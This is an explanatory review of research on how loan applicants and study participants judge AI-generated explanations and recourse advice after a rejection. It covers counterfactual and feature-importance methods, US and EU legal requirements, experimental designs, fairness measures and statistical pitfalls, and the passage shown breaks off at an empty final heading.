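# How people judge AI explanations and recourse after an adverse decision such as a loan rejection

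## Rejected loans, explanations and recourse

An adverse decision denies a person something they asked for, such as a loan, a job or a visa. Lenders increasingly make these decisions using statistical models that estimate, from an applicant's records, how likely the applicant is to repay. A lender that rejects an application can do so without explanation, give reasons, or suggest what the applicant might change before trying again. Computer scientists have published dozens of algorithms for producing these reasons and suggestions, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union require some form of explanation. Researchers study whether the explanations help the people who receive them, mostly by showing people a real or imagined refusal with one of several explanations and asking how fair it seems, how sensible the reasons are and whether they would follow the advice.

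A loan applicant is a decision subject, the person a decision is about. The loan officer who reads the applicant's score is an operator, someone who uses the system to do a job. The two need different things from an explanation. Operators see many cases, can often overrule the model, and want to know when they should, whereas decision subjects see only their own case and cannot overrule the model. If both read that the applicant's debt is too high, the officer may check the record, while the applicant may check it, pay off the debt, or feel insulted. Results from studies of loan officers therefore can't be assumed to apply to applicants.

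### From application to notice

Take an invented lender that looks at only two facts, or features: yearly income and outstanding debt. It computes

score = 2 × income / 10,000 − debt / 1,000

and approves anyone who scores 6 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 2,000 scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the lender turns her down. Real models take in many more features and combine them in ways that nobody could write on one line, but the sequence is the same. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe it as a decision function, which turns a person's features into a number, followed by a threshold, which turns the number into a yes or a no. The applicant usually sees neither. She sees a notice, and the lender has several ways to write it.

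| Kind of explanation | What this applicant might read | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "We cannot offer you this loan." | Neither |
| List of factors | "We considered your income and your debt." | Why? (loosely) |
| Feature importance | "Your income counted most against you, then your debt." | Why? |
| Similar past case | "We also refused an applicant with an income of 31,000 and a debt of 2,500." | Why? (by comparison) |
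| Counterfactual | "With an income of 40,000 you would have got the loan." | Why?, with a hint of what now |
| Plan of action | "Pay off your debt of 2,000 and apply again." | What now? |

The two questions in the last column come from *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020), which reviews more than fifty technical papers. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender said no and what she can do to get the loan in future. According to the survey, she needs answers to both before she has recourse, meaning a set of changes, or plan, that would turn the refusal into an approval.

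A feature-importance explanation ranks the factors that weighed most in the decision, but the ranking depends on the lender's average applicant as well as the person refused. SHAP, a popular method for computing it, takes the gap between the applicant's score and the average score and splits it into one contribution per feature. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 40,000 and owes 1,000, which gives an average score of 7. The refused applicant scores 3 points lower. Income accounts for 2 of those points and debt for 1, so income ranks first. Now suppose the average applicant earns 32,000 and owes 500. The average score drops to 5.9, and the gap shrinks to 1.9 points, of which income accounts for 0.4 and debt for 1.5. Debt now ranks first, although neither the refused applicant nor the scoring formula has changed. In both cases she would have been approved with a higher income or no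 debt, but the ranking does not show how much either would need to change.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different, and by how much, for the decision to change. Karimi and colleagues warn against reading it as an instruction. The algorithm that finds a counterfactual changes entries on the application form independently of one another, but in an applicant's life one change can bring others with it. A new job that pays 10,000 more may also reset her years with her employer, which a model that considers more features might count against her. She cannot change some entries at all. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. That a similar student born elsewhere would have got the visa may be a good explanation, but the student cannot act on it. They place features such as a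 credit score between a bank balance, which a person can change directly, and a birthplace, which nobody can change. A credit score changes only as a consequence of something else, such as regular debt payments.

Even when the advice concerns something an applicant can change, she has to add her own assumptions. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan. She expects that a raise to $55,000 would let her save $5,000 a year, so she plans to reapply at 34. She is assuming that a balance above the target is as good as the target itself, and that having a higher income and being two years older will not hurt her application. She may also suppose that people much like her would get the same advice. With the two-feature formula above, her first assumption would be safe, since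 extra income never lowers the score. With a more complicated model, such as a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees, all of these assumptions can fail, and she has no way to find out. Günther and colleagues propose that the lender attach an "explanation card" stating the limits of the advice. Their example, built on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to put 100 marks into savings, then warns that the advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, a condition few people would have guessed.

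### Recourse as an optimisation

Most algorithms treat the search for a counterfactual as a problem of finding the nearest profile that the model approves. In the notation of Karimi and colleagues, slightly simplified:

minimise dist(x, x₀) over all plausible profiles x, subject to h(x) = approve

Here x₀ is the profile the applicant submitted, h is the lender's whole rule (score, then threshold), and dist is a function that measures how far apart two profiles are. A "plausible" profile is one that a real person could have, which excludes profiles with negative debt, for example. Some algorithms go further and return only profiles that already occur in the lender's data.

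For the applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 2,000, either of two changes alone reaches the threshold of 6 exactly. With an income of 40,000 and the same debt, she scores 8 − 2 = 6. With the same income and no debt, she scores 6 − 0 = 6. Smaller changes to both can also give 6, as with an income of 35,000 and a debt of 1,000. All of these satisfy the constraint, so the distance function determines which one is selected.

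One common way to measure distance divides each change by the typical spread of that feature among applicants and adds up the results. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and debts by 1,000, a raise of 10,000 counts as 1 and clearing a debt of 2,000 counts as 2, so the algorithm recommends the raise. If debts typically vary by 4,000, clearing the debt counts as only 0.5 and becomes the nearest option. The spread is calculated from the lender's other customers, so it doesn't measure how hard either change would be for this applicant. The recommendation also depends on how the changes are added up. With the first pair of spreads, a straight-line distance, which squares the changes before summing them, leads to an income of 38,000 and a debt of 1,600, which requires two smaller changes instead of one large one. Karimi and colleagues note that many researchers prefer plans with fewer changes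 because they think people find them easier to interpret, and that others dispute this.

The formula doesn't determine which change this person would make. Someone with modest savings could pay off 2,000 of debt in an afternoon but might wait years for a raise of 10,000. Someone who has no savings but is about to move from part-time to full-time work would choose the higher income.

Karimi and colleagues therefore set a second problem beside the first:

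minimise cost(a; x₀) over all feasible actions a, subject to h(the profile that results from a) = approve

The search is now over actions the applicant could take, and "the profile that results" includes their side effects, so a new job brings shorter tenure along with higher pay. Cost stands for her effort. It differs from distance because the gap between two bank balances is the same in both directions, but spending $500 is easier than saving it. Karimi and colleagues argue that minimal effort should be the primary goal, and that a nearest profile which takes more effort than necessary is of secondary importance to the individual. Yet most of the algorithms they review look for the nearest profile. Finding the actions that take the least effort requires a causal model of how the features affect one another, which a lender cannot learn from its lending data alone.

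### What the law requires

In the United States, a creditor that turns down a consumer must send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to be specific. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score, so "you scored 4 and needed 6" would not be enough. Lenders generally give no more than four short reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limit. They do not have to tell the applicant how to get approved.

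The reasons must also be true to the model, which is hard to check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons with a method related to SHAP. It also compares standard tests of whether an explanation reflects what a model does. One test removes the cited features and measures how far the model's support for its decision falls, while another keeps only those features and measures how much support remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

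European applicants rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It entitles people who face a solely automated decision with significant effects to "meaningful information" about the logic involved. For years lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of one's own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An algorithm had rated a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company had declined to explain, citing trade secrets among other grounds. According to BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation. The company had to set out the procedure and principles behind her profile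 intelligibly and in enough detail for her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. Recourse algorithms have a different purpose, which is to show applicants what they could do to satisfy the lender.

As written, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. It lets a person significantly affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, according to the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* points out. Because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the right, it would matter most when a human officer decides using a score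 and the decision is not solely automated.

It is unclear whether an applicant can invoke Article 86 in December 2026, so for now the GDPR is the more certain legal basis. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the privacy think tank FPF. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postpones to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a credit model high-risk do not apply yet. The amended Act also exempts most private lenders whose systems are already in use when those rules begin to apply, unless they later change the design significantly.

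### What neither the law nor the algorithm supplies

Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who receives it. A court can require meaningful information without knowing which of the six notices in the table an ordinary applicant would find meaningful. Lenders choosing their principal reasons have little guidance either, as Karimi and colleagues cite legal scholarship that finds no formal guidance in the law on how to measure which reasons are most salient. Someone also has to define the distance and cost measures that the algorithms use, and Karimi and colleagues write that "such definitions cannot arise from a technical perspective alone". Günther and colleagues attribute plausible mistaken inferences to loan applicants, but they arrived at these by reasoning and leave it to future user studies to establish what people actually conclude from a notice. A lender can compute from its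 model that a raise and a cleared debt would each bring the applicant to 6, but to learn which of them she would attempt, and whether hearing about either would make the refusal seem any fairer to her, researchers have to show people the notice and ask them.

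## How the studies are designed and what they measure

The most direct test of an explanation would follow people whose bank has just turned them down, give reasons to only some of them, and record what they think and do next. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), which presents an algorithm that fits plans to an applicant's preferences, notes that this is difficult because the test needs people who feel a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. Researchers simulate the rejection instead. Some simulations put participants much closer to the applicant's position than others, and how close they come limits the questions each can answer.

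### Staging a refusal

In the simplest design, participants read about somebody else being refused. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, told 397 people that a finance company had denied an individual's application for a home loan. Most of them also read the facts the company had considered, such as an income of $3,069 a month and a requested loan of $71,000, and all of them rated the company's system. This is a vignette study, an experiment in which participants read or imagine a scenario and answer questions about it. It can show how an onlooker judges a lender, but it reveals little about willingness to act, because an onlooker loses nothing by the refusal and has no next application to plan.

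Other vignettes ask participants to imagine being the applicant. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that they wanted to buy a house and that AI systems at five banks had all rejected them. Each participant read five letters. One gave no reason, two named a factor (too low a bank balance or too low an income), and two gave advice (raise monthly income by 10% or ask for a loan 10% smaller). The letters gave no actual amounts, so participants could not tell whether the imagined income really was low. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, gave participants specific details about the applicant. They imagined having the characteristics of a particular woman in a German credit dataset, whom the model rejected but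 would have approved as a man. Participants therefore had facts to reason from, but those facts described a stranger, and about half the sample had to imagine being a different sex.

For *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima collected job, housing and education details in 2023 from 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. Two weeks later, they sent each worker a refusal with five recourse plans built from those details. Participants could judge the plans using what they knew about their own lives, such as how likely their employer was to promote them. The refusals were still simulated, since the researchers rejected everyone, and participants saw different plans, which complicates the analysis.

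Interactive tools let participants test the system. In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants submitted ten simulated loan applications, varying details such as income and the amount requested, and the explanations they received ranged from none to one they could query. Researchers can see how people work out what a system does, which they couldn't if participants only read a single letter. However, participants' choices of inputs affect how many refusals they get, and a refusal based on invented details has no real consequences for them.

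In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024), participants played small-business owners who started with 600 coins and could apply for a loan up to ten times. Each application cost 50 coins and each approval paid 100. Before applying, players could spend 5 coins to try to raise their credit score by one level, and after the first round they could also quit. Participants received a cash bonus of $2 for every 500 coins they had left.

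Under these rules, an application paid off on average only if the chance of approval was above one half, which for the study's unbiased model meant a credit score above 600. In the first of the three experiments, an attempt to improve succeeded 44% of the time, and each success added 7 percentage points to the chance of approval, worth 7 coins per application. An attempt was worth about 3 coins (0.44 × 7) for each later application, so it recovered its cost after two. Gemalmaz and Yin counted attempts and applications and collected fairness ratings. Players in the group the model was biased against rated it as less fair, but they applied and tried to improve about as often as everyone else. The stakes were small, with a maximum bonus of $4.40, and players tried to improve their credit with just a click. They got no reasons for the decisions, so the game tests reactions to a model rather than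 to an explanation.

### Comparisons, controls and checks

Schoeffer and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one kind of notice. One group got no explanation, another a list of eleven factors, a third the list plus a ranking of the factors' importance, and the last all of this plus three counterfactuals. Each notice contained everything in the one before, so the difference between neighbouring groups shows what the addition contributes. But no group saw counterfactuals alone, so their effect is hard to separate from that of getting more information. An earlier pilot, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), included a counterfactual-only group.

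Langer and Valera had every participant rate all five letters, in random order. This within-subjects design needs fewer participants because comparing each person's ratings with one another removes the effect of some people giving high marks to everything. But participants also saw the letter without reasons alongside four more informative ones, which an applicant who receives one letter never does, and this contrast may exaggerate the gap in ratings. Studies of preference raise a similar problem, because people can prefer one notice to another even if neither makes a refusal easier to take. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that counterfactuals were less popular in general than researchers tend to assume, though the aversion to them shrank after a loan denial.

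Some experiments combine the two designs. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) had participants play loan officers, gave each one of six kinds of assistance, and included cases where the AI's prediction was correct and cases where it was wrong. Researchers can score participants' decisions in this role, but not when participants play the applicant, who doesn't make a decision.

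The size of any effect also depends on what the control group is told. Langer and Valera's control letter only announced the rejection. Schoeffer and colleagues' control group received no explanation and also did not learn that the decision was automated, so a gap between that group and the rest mixes the effect of an explanation with the effect of knowing that a machine decided. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) documents an experiment by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders. Its control message compared the applicant's data with the average for past applicants and invited her to challenge the decision if she thought something was wrong. An explanation that does no better than this message may still be much better than no explanation.

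A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants noticed the difference the researchers meant to create. Langer and Valera used three, including one that measured agreement with "I found the explanation to be actionable". The advice letters scored higher than the letters that named a factor, as intended. But Langer and Valera acknowledge that advice also reveals more about how the system works, so the higher scores don't prove that actionability improved people's reactions. By mistake, the letters naming a factor covered bank balance and income, while the advice covered income and loan amount, so only income appears in both.

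Attention checks identify people who click through without reading. Langer and Valera dropped 18 of 156 participants, including four who failed such a check and ten who asked that their data not be used. John-Mathews filtered out 10%. Gemalmaz and Yin required participants to answer five comprehension questions correctly before starting the game. The FCA instead kept everyone who had seen a message and counted missing answers as wrong. This lowers the scores somewhat, but it avoids a sample made up only of the most patient people.

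### What participants are asked

The fairness questions come largely from psychological research on justice in organisations, which examines how employees judge their employers' treatment of them. Psychologists in this field distinguish between the fairness of outcomes, the procedures behind them, personal treatment and the information people receive. Schoeffer and colleagues and Langer and Valera both drew on Jason Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire.

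| Measure | Sample wording | Study and number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Informational fairness | "Were explanations regarding the decision reasonable?" | Langer and Valera, 4 |
| Procedural fairness | "Have those procedures been free of bias?" | Langer and Valera, 4 |
| Fairness of the decision | "I think that the decision itself was fair." | Langer and Valera, 2 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | "I think I can trust the automated decision system." | Schoeffer and colleagues, 6 |
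| Perceived reasonableness | Is the plan "a reasonable explanation for the rejection"? | Tominaga and colleagues, 1 |
| Willingness to act | Would you "carry out the plan"? | Tominaga and colleagues, 1 |
| Willingness to contest | Do you wish to contest the decision? (paraphrase) | John-Mathews, 1 |

Informational fairness is the judgment that the lender gave adequate and honest reasons, and procedural fairness is the judgment that it reached its decision by a fair process. A participant can rate the two differently. For example, the notices that Schoeffer and colleagues wrote listed gender and marital status among the factors considered. A participant might welcome that disclosure but conclude from it that the procedure discriminates. She would then rate informational fairness high and procedural fairness low.

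The informational measure also overlaps with the treatment, because participants rate whether the letter's explanations were reasonable. A letter with no explanation is almost certain to score low, and Langer and Valera's participants gave theirs about 1.7 out of 5. When a letter does give a reason, part of the increase in the score shows only that participants noticed it. By contrast, participants had to guess the answer to the procedural question, whether the system was free of bias, because none of the five letters contained anything about how it treats different groups.

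Perceived trustworthiness is how able, honest and well-meaning a person rates the system. In studies of loan officers, researchers can also measure reliance, which is whether an officer follows the system's advice. They can't measure this in applicants, because an applicant cannot choose whether to follow a refusal.

Researchers seldom ask directly how far people accept the refusal itself. Langer and Valera come close by asking how attractive the bank still seems, for example whether participants would recommend it to others. Tominaga and colleagues write about people's propensity to accept a plan, but they measured it by asking whether the plan was "a reasonable explanation for the rejection of your loan application", which is a question about perceived reasonableness. Someone could find the reason sensible and still not accept the refusal, perhaps because she thinks the bank's standard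 is too strict. To measure willingness to act, they asked whether participants would "carry out the plan presented by the AI system" to get approved. Participants answered both questions on a seven-point scale from "Strongly no" to "Strongly yes".

To study willingness to contest a decision, John-Mathews collected free-text comments as well as ratings. Of the 800 participants, 46% wrote something critical and nobody wrote anything positive. About three quarters of the critics disputed the calculation, for instance by saying that the applicant could afford the repayments. The rest rejected the whole approach, saying for example that banking decisions should be more humane. A single rating cannot distinguish these two kinds of complaint. People may also want to contest a decision without being able to do it well, so the FCA tested whether participants could tell correct decisions from mistaken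 ones. It warns that extra information can impair people's ability to challenge errors.

### Why one person gives conflicting ratings

A hypothetical respondent in the car-loan experiment is 29, rents her home and has spent two years as an ordinary employee. One plan tells her to start using LinkedIn. She could do that tonight, so she gives it 7 for willingness to act, but she finds it an absurd reason to refuse her a car loan and gives it 1 for reasonableness. Another plan requires ten years' service and a section head's post. She can see why a lender would prefer such a borrower, so she gives it 6 for reasonableness, but she cannot carry it out and gives it 1 for willingness to act. Averaging the two ratings would give 4 for the LinkedIn plan and 3.5 for the promotion plan, and a researcher might conclude that she felt much the same about both.

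Real participants split in similar ways. One gave the top mark for reasonableness to a plan that included rising from employee to company president, and commented, "The career is too different". Another, whose plan was only to work longer hours, said they would have done it "in a heartbeat".

### The Actionability Assessment Tool

Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, object that researchers have usually relied on their own intuition when calling an explanation actionable. They define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to work out how to change the decision. To develop a questionnaire that measures this, they reviewed questionnaires from other fields, including those for judging patient leaflets, management research and online security advice. They began with 22 questions on eight topics and ended with seven questions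 on five.

The researchers tested the questionnaire in two studies with a total of 165 people, comparing counterfactuals with two other kinds of explanation: prototypes, which describe a typical case, and directives, which recommend specific actions for reaching the counterfactual profile. In the first study, participants saw pairs of explanations and picked the more "actionable" one. The researchers left the word undefined to avoid steering the answers. Participants favoured directives over counterfactuals and counterfactuals over prototypes, both for loan decisions and for predictions that an employee would resign.

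In the second study, other participants rated the same explanations with the seven questions. If the questionnaire works, its ratings should put the explanations in the same order as the first study. Ratings of directives and prototypes differed significantly on every question for loans, but the finer distinctions were less consistent.

| The information… | Directive and counterfactual differ? | Counterfactual and prototype differ? |
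|---|---|---|
| is clear and easy to understand | No | Yes |
| helps me understand the reasons for the decision | Yes | Yes |
| is relevant to my circumstances | No | Yes |
| is socially appropriate | No | Yes |
| lets me correct misunderstandings about my situation | No | No |
| lets me identify at least one feasible action | No | No |
| lets me break an action into explicit steps | Yes | No |

The question about a feasible action is the closest to the definition, yet ratings on it did not distinguish directives from counterfactuals. One participant suggested that this is because the average person already knows some ways to improve a credit score, so a counterfactual can be enough of a hint. The first four questions measure qualities that any good explanation should have, so high ratings on them alone are weak evidence that an explanation helps people act. Singh and colleagues analyse each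 question separately instead of adding up a total, so readers can see the ratings for feasible action on their own.

The ratings also depend on the participant's role. In the resignation scenarios, participants played the employee's supervisor, and their answers about personal relevance and social appropriateness no longer distinguished between any of the explanations. The validation is also weak because only about 40 people rated explanations in each setting. In the loan setting, two of the four scenarios ended in approval and each participant saw three, so everyone rated at least one explanation of an approval, which few applicants would want to change. Singh and colleagues point out that they measured perceived actionability and leave open whether people who rate an explanation highly can act on it.

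### Statistical problems to look for

Researchers usually convert answers such as "No" and "Neutral" into numbers and average them, which assumes that adjacent answers are equally far apart. Suppose that both people in group A answer "Neutral" (4), while in group B one answers "No" (2) and the other "Strongly yes" (7). Group B has the higher average, 4.5 to 4. But if people see "Neutral" as closer to yes than to no, so that it belongs at 5, the same answers give group A the higher average, 5 to 4.5.

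Some statistical tests use only the order of the answers, so they don't assume that the steps between answers are equal. Schoeffer and colleagues and Singh and colleagues used such tests to compare explanations. Tominaga and colleagues instead treated their seven steps as numbers, and John-Mathews compared averages. The FCA grouped answers to attitude questions into two categories, counting "Somewhat confident" and "Very confident" as confident and everything else as not. This makes the results easy to read but hides how strongly people feel.

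Several ratings from one person contain less information than the same number from different people. If n people give m ratings each, and r is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, then for estimating an overall average the ratings are worth

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Langer and Valera's 138 participants rated five letters each, which makes 690 ratings per measure. If r were 0.5, those would be worth only 230. Comparisons between letters suffer less, because a participant's general generosity cancels out when the analysis gives each person her own baseline. Langer and Valera did this, and so did Tominaga and colleagues, who also let the effect of a plan's size vary from person to person.

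Small samples are common in this field. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) used three undergraduate research assistants with a background in computer science as stand-ins for 100 hypothetical applicants, so its 300 judgments came from only three people. The FCA calculated that it needed 2,215 participants per group to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably. By similar arithmetic, groups of 100, the size John-Mathews used, can reliably detect only differences of around 20 points. A study with groups that small can therefore miss an effect large enough to matter to a regulator. Running many comparisons raises the risk of false positives, because at the usual 5% threshold about one test in twenty shows a significant difference when no real one exists. The FCA compared three messages with its control, so it tightened the threshold to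 1.67%.

If a measure has only one question, no other answers can offset a participant's misreading of it, and researchers cannot check whether people answer consistently. Tominaga and colleagues used one question each for reasonableness and willingness to act, and John-Mathews used one each for fairness, trust and the wish to contest. With several questions, researchers can calculate Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers become more strongly correlated. Schoeffer and colleagues report 0.87 for informational fairness and 0.94 for trustworthiness. Alpha can also be high because questions repeat each other, and two of their six trust questions ask for agreement that the system "is trustworthy".

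The hardest problem to spot is treating correlated ratings as a chain of causes, which statisticians call mediation. Schoeffer and colleagues fitted a model in which each step up in information raises informational fairness by 0.37, and each point of informational fairness raises trustworthiness by 0.78. This gives an indirect effect of 0.29 (0.37 × 0.78), and adding the direct effect of −0.09 gives a total of 0.20. Because the researchers assigned the notices at random, they have good grounds for saying that the notices caused the total effect, but they could not randomly assign feelings of informational fairness. A participant who likes technology may rate both fairness and trust highly, or her trust in the system may make her rate the information as fairer. The split into 0.29 and −0.09 depends on the assumption that fairness affects trust rather than the reverse, which Schoeffer and colleagues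 take from earlier research.

In Langer and Valera's data, ratings of actionability, fairness and the bank's attractiveness correlate with one another at between 0.57 and 0.66. These correlations use each person's average over all five letters, so they show that people who gave high ratings on one measure tended to give high ratings on the others, not that a more actionable letter makes a bank more attractive. When Langer and Valera compared the two advice letters directly, participants rated the advice to borrow less as more actionable than the advice to earn more, but they rated the bank that gave it as less attractive.

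## The view that giving reasons makes a rejection seem fairer

People who hold this view argue that applicants judge a refusal partly by its outcome and partly by whether they received adequate and honest reasons. If so, more and better information should raise this second kind of fairness, called informational fairness, even though the loan is still refused. Applicants who feel that a lender has been open with them should also trust it more.

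The idea comes from research on how people react to bad news from employers and other authorities. The psychologists Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano proposed that people who receive such news ask themselves whether a different decision would have left them better off, whether the decision-maker could have decided differently, and whether it should have. A loan applicant who is refused without reasons knows the answer to the first question but has to guess the answers to the other two. She may suppose that a clerk mistyped her income, or that the lender dislikes her neighbourhood. If the lender tells her that people with her income and debt often fail to repay, she may be just as disappointed, but she has less reason to think it should have approved her.

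Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, tested this theory by pooling results from 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected judgments of fairness and responses such as cooperation and retaliation, and they helped more after unfavourable outcomes. Excuses ("the rules left us no choice") worked better than justifications ("we had a choice, and this was the right one"). A loan notice that cites the applicant's debt is a justification, the less effective kind of explanation. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, reviewed 183 studies and found that people's judgments of outcomes, procedures and information tend to rise and fall together, but that each adds something to their overall sense of fairness. Reasons may therefore matter even when the outcome is bad.

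### Adding information one piece at a time

Jakob Schoeffer, Niklas Kuehl and Yvette Machowski examined whether the same holds for automated loan rejections. For all three studies, they trained a random forest on a public dataset of 614 home-loan applications, 480 of which had no missing values. The model was about 80% accurate. Participants read about applicants it had rejected, with explanations computed from the model.

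The pilot, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, had 58 participants, who saw the factors alone, the factors with a ranking, or the factors with a ranking and three counterfactuals. The researchers left out a planned group that would have seen only counterfactuals. On five-point scales, informational fairness averaged 2.79 among those who saw only the factors and 3.92 among those who saw everything. Perceived trustworthiness rose from 2.92 to 3.83. Procedural fairness rose less, from 3.28 to 3.91, and the increase was no longer clearly significant once the researchers accounted for participants' gender. With about 19 people in each group, they urged "utmost caution" in interpreting the numbers.

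The much larger 2022 experiment added a group that got no explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues also asked what information was missing.

| What participants saw | Informational fairness (1–5) | Perceived trustworthiness (1–5) | Share who had enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| Factors | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Factors and ranking | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Factors, ranking and counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

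The last column may overstate satisfaction, since it counts everyone who left the question blank as satisfied. Compared with no explanation, the fullest notice raised participants' scores for informational fairness by 0.97 points and for trustworthiness by 0.50. The standard deviations, which measure how much the scores varied, were 0.87 and 0.84, so the gains were about 1.1 and 0.6 standard deviations. Psychologists would usually call the first effect large and the second medium.

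A bare list of factors did not significantly improve ratings of informational fairness or trustworthiness. The ranking and the counterfactuals each then added a significant improvement in informational fairness. No single addition significantly improved trustworthiness, although two together did. In the larger experiment, going from the list of factors to the fullest notice added 0.75 points of informational fairness and 0.41 of trustworthiness, compared with 1.13 and 0.91 in the pilot. Small samples often produce exaggerated estimates, so the larger experiment's figures are the better guide.

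The group without an explanation averaged 2.71, only a little below the midpoint, and one participant said that this way of communicating a refusal "seems to be standard practice". Langer and Valera's participants could compare a letter without reasons with four better ones, and they judged it much more harshly, although different questions and scenarios may explain part of the gap.

Schoeffer and colleagues asked participants only whether they had enough information to judge, and deliberately did not ask about the fairness of the outcome or the procedure. These scores therefore do not show whether participants thought the refusal itself was fair.

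### Feeling informed and learning the reason

One notice in the 2022 experiment described an unmarried man with a good credit history who wanted to borrow $71,000 over 480 months. The ranking of features put credit history first, although a good credit history is unlikely to have counted against him. The researchers computed the ranking by scrambling one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. The ranking describes the model as a whole, so it is the same for every applicant, and participants could not learn from it why the model had refused this man. Yet adding it raised informational fairness from 2.93 to 3.30, so people can evidently feel better informed about a refusal without learning the reason for it.

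The counterfactuals did concern his case. He would have got the loan if a co-applicant had earned at least $800 a month, if he had asked to repay within 408 months, or if the property had been in a rural area. Nobody in the group that read counterfactuals asked why the system had rejected the applicants, but people in every other group did. Part of the improvement may come from the hint about how to get approved rather than from the reasons themselves.

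Participants' comments suggest why trustworthiness rose only about half as much as informational fairness. When the lender disclosed more, participants found more to object to. Among the comments on inappropriate factors, 72% called certain factors irrelevant to repayment and 28% called the use of some factors, especially gender, morally wrong. Participants often assumed that a lender that considered gender had bad intentions, though many were reassured to see it ranked last. In the researchers' statistical model, information had a small negative direct effect on trust (−0.09), which fits this explanation if the researchers are right about which attitude causes which.

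Other participants thought the explanations contradicted common sense or each other. One expected a longer repayment term to help, not a shorter one. Another found it odd that the loan term was near the bottom of the ranking even though changing it would have secured the loan. A feature that rarely matters can still decide a borderline case, but the notice didn't explain this. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that lenders who combine several kinds of explanation need to make them consistent, which is technically difficult because separate algorithms usually generate them.

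### Human decision-makers and AI literacy

In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) tested whether people judge a loan refusal differently when it comes from a person rather than an automated system. They gave 196 people the fullest notice, telling half that an automated system had refused the loan and half that a person had. The researchers expected the person to score higher, but informational fairness averaged 3.68 for the automated system and 3.47 for the person, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Trustworthiness did not differ significantly. Many participants thought the automated system was fair because it was objective, and one wrote that "there is no room for subjectivity".

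Everyone received a full explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation caused the machine's advantage. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises another study with more direct evidence, in which explanations significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

The Schoeffer studies also measured AI literacy by asking participants how much they knew about AI, whether they worked with it and how confident they felt using it. In the 2022 experiment, each extra point of literacy was associated with 0.59 more points of informational fairness and 0.44 more of trustworthiness. The simple correlations were modest, at 0.25 and 0.18, compared with 0.52 and 0.48 in the pilot. In the comparison of humans and machines, the more literate half of the participants rated the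 machine significantly higher than the human on both measures, while the less literate half showed no significant difference. That alone does not show that the two halves differ, because one result can fall just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it. A direct test would compare the two gaps.

Enthusiasm for AI could raise people's ratings of both their own knowledge and the system, so these correlations do not show that teaching applicants about AI would make refusals seem fairer. A third factor could also explain the link between informational fairness and trustworthiness, but that link is consistent across all three studies, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.72.

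The three studies are also not fully independent, because they share a dataset, a model, a recruitment platform and a research team. Participants were 25 or 26 years old on average, and between 42% and 53% were students. Only 31% of those in the pilot had ever applied for a loan, and all the participants were judging somebody else's rejection.

### Wanting an explanation

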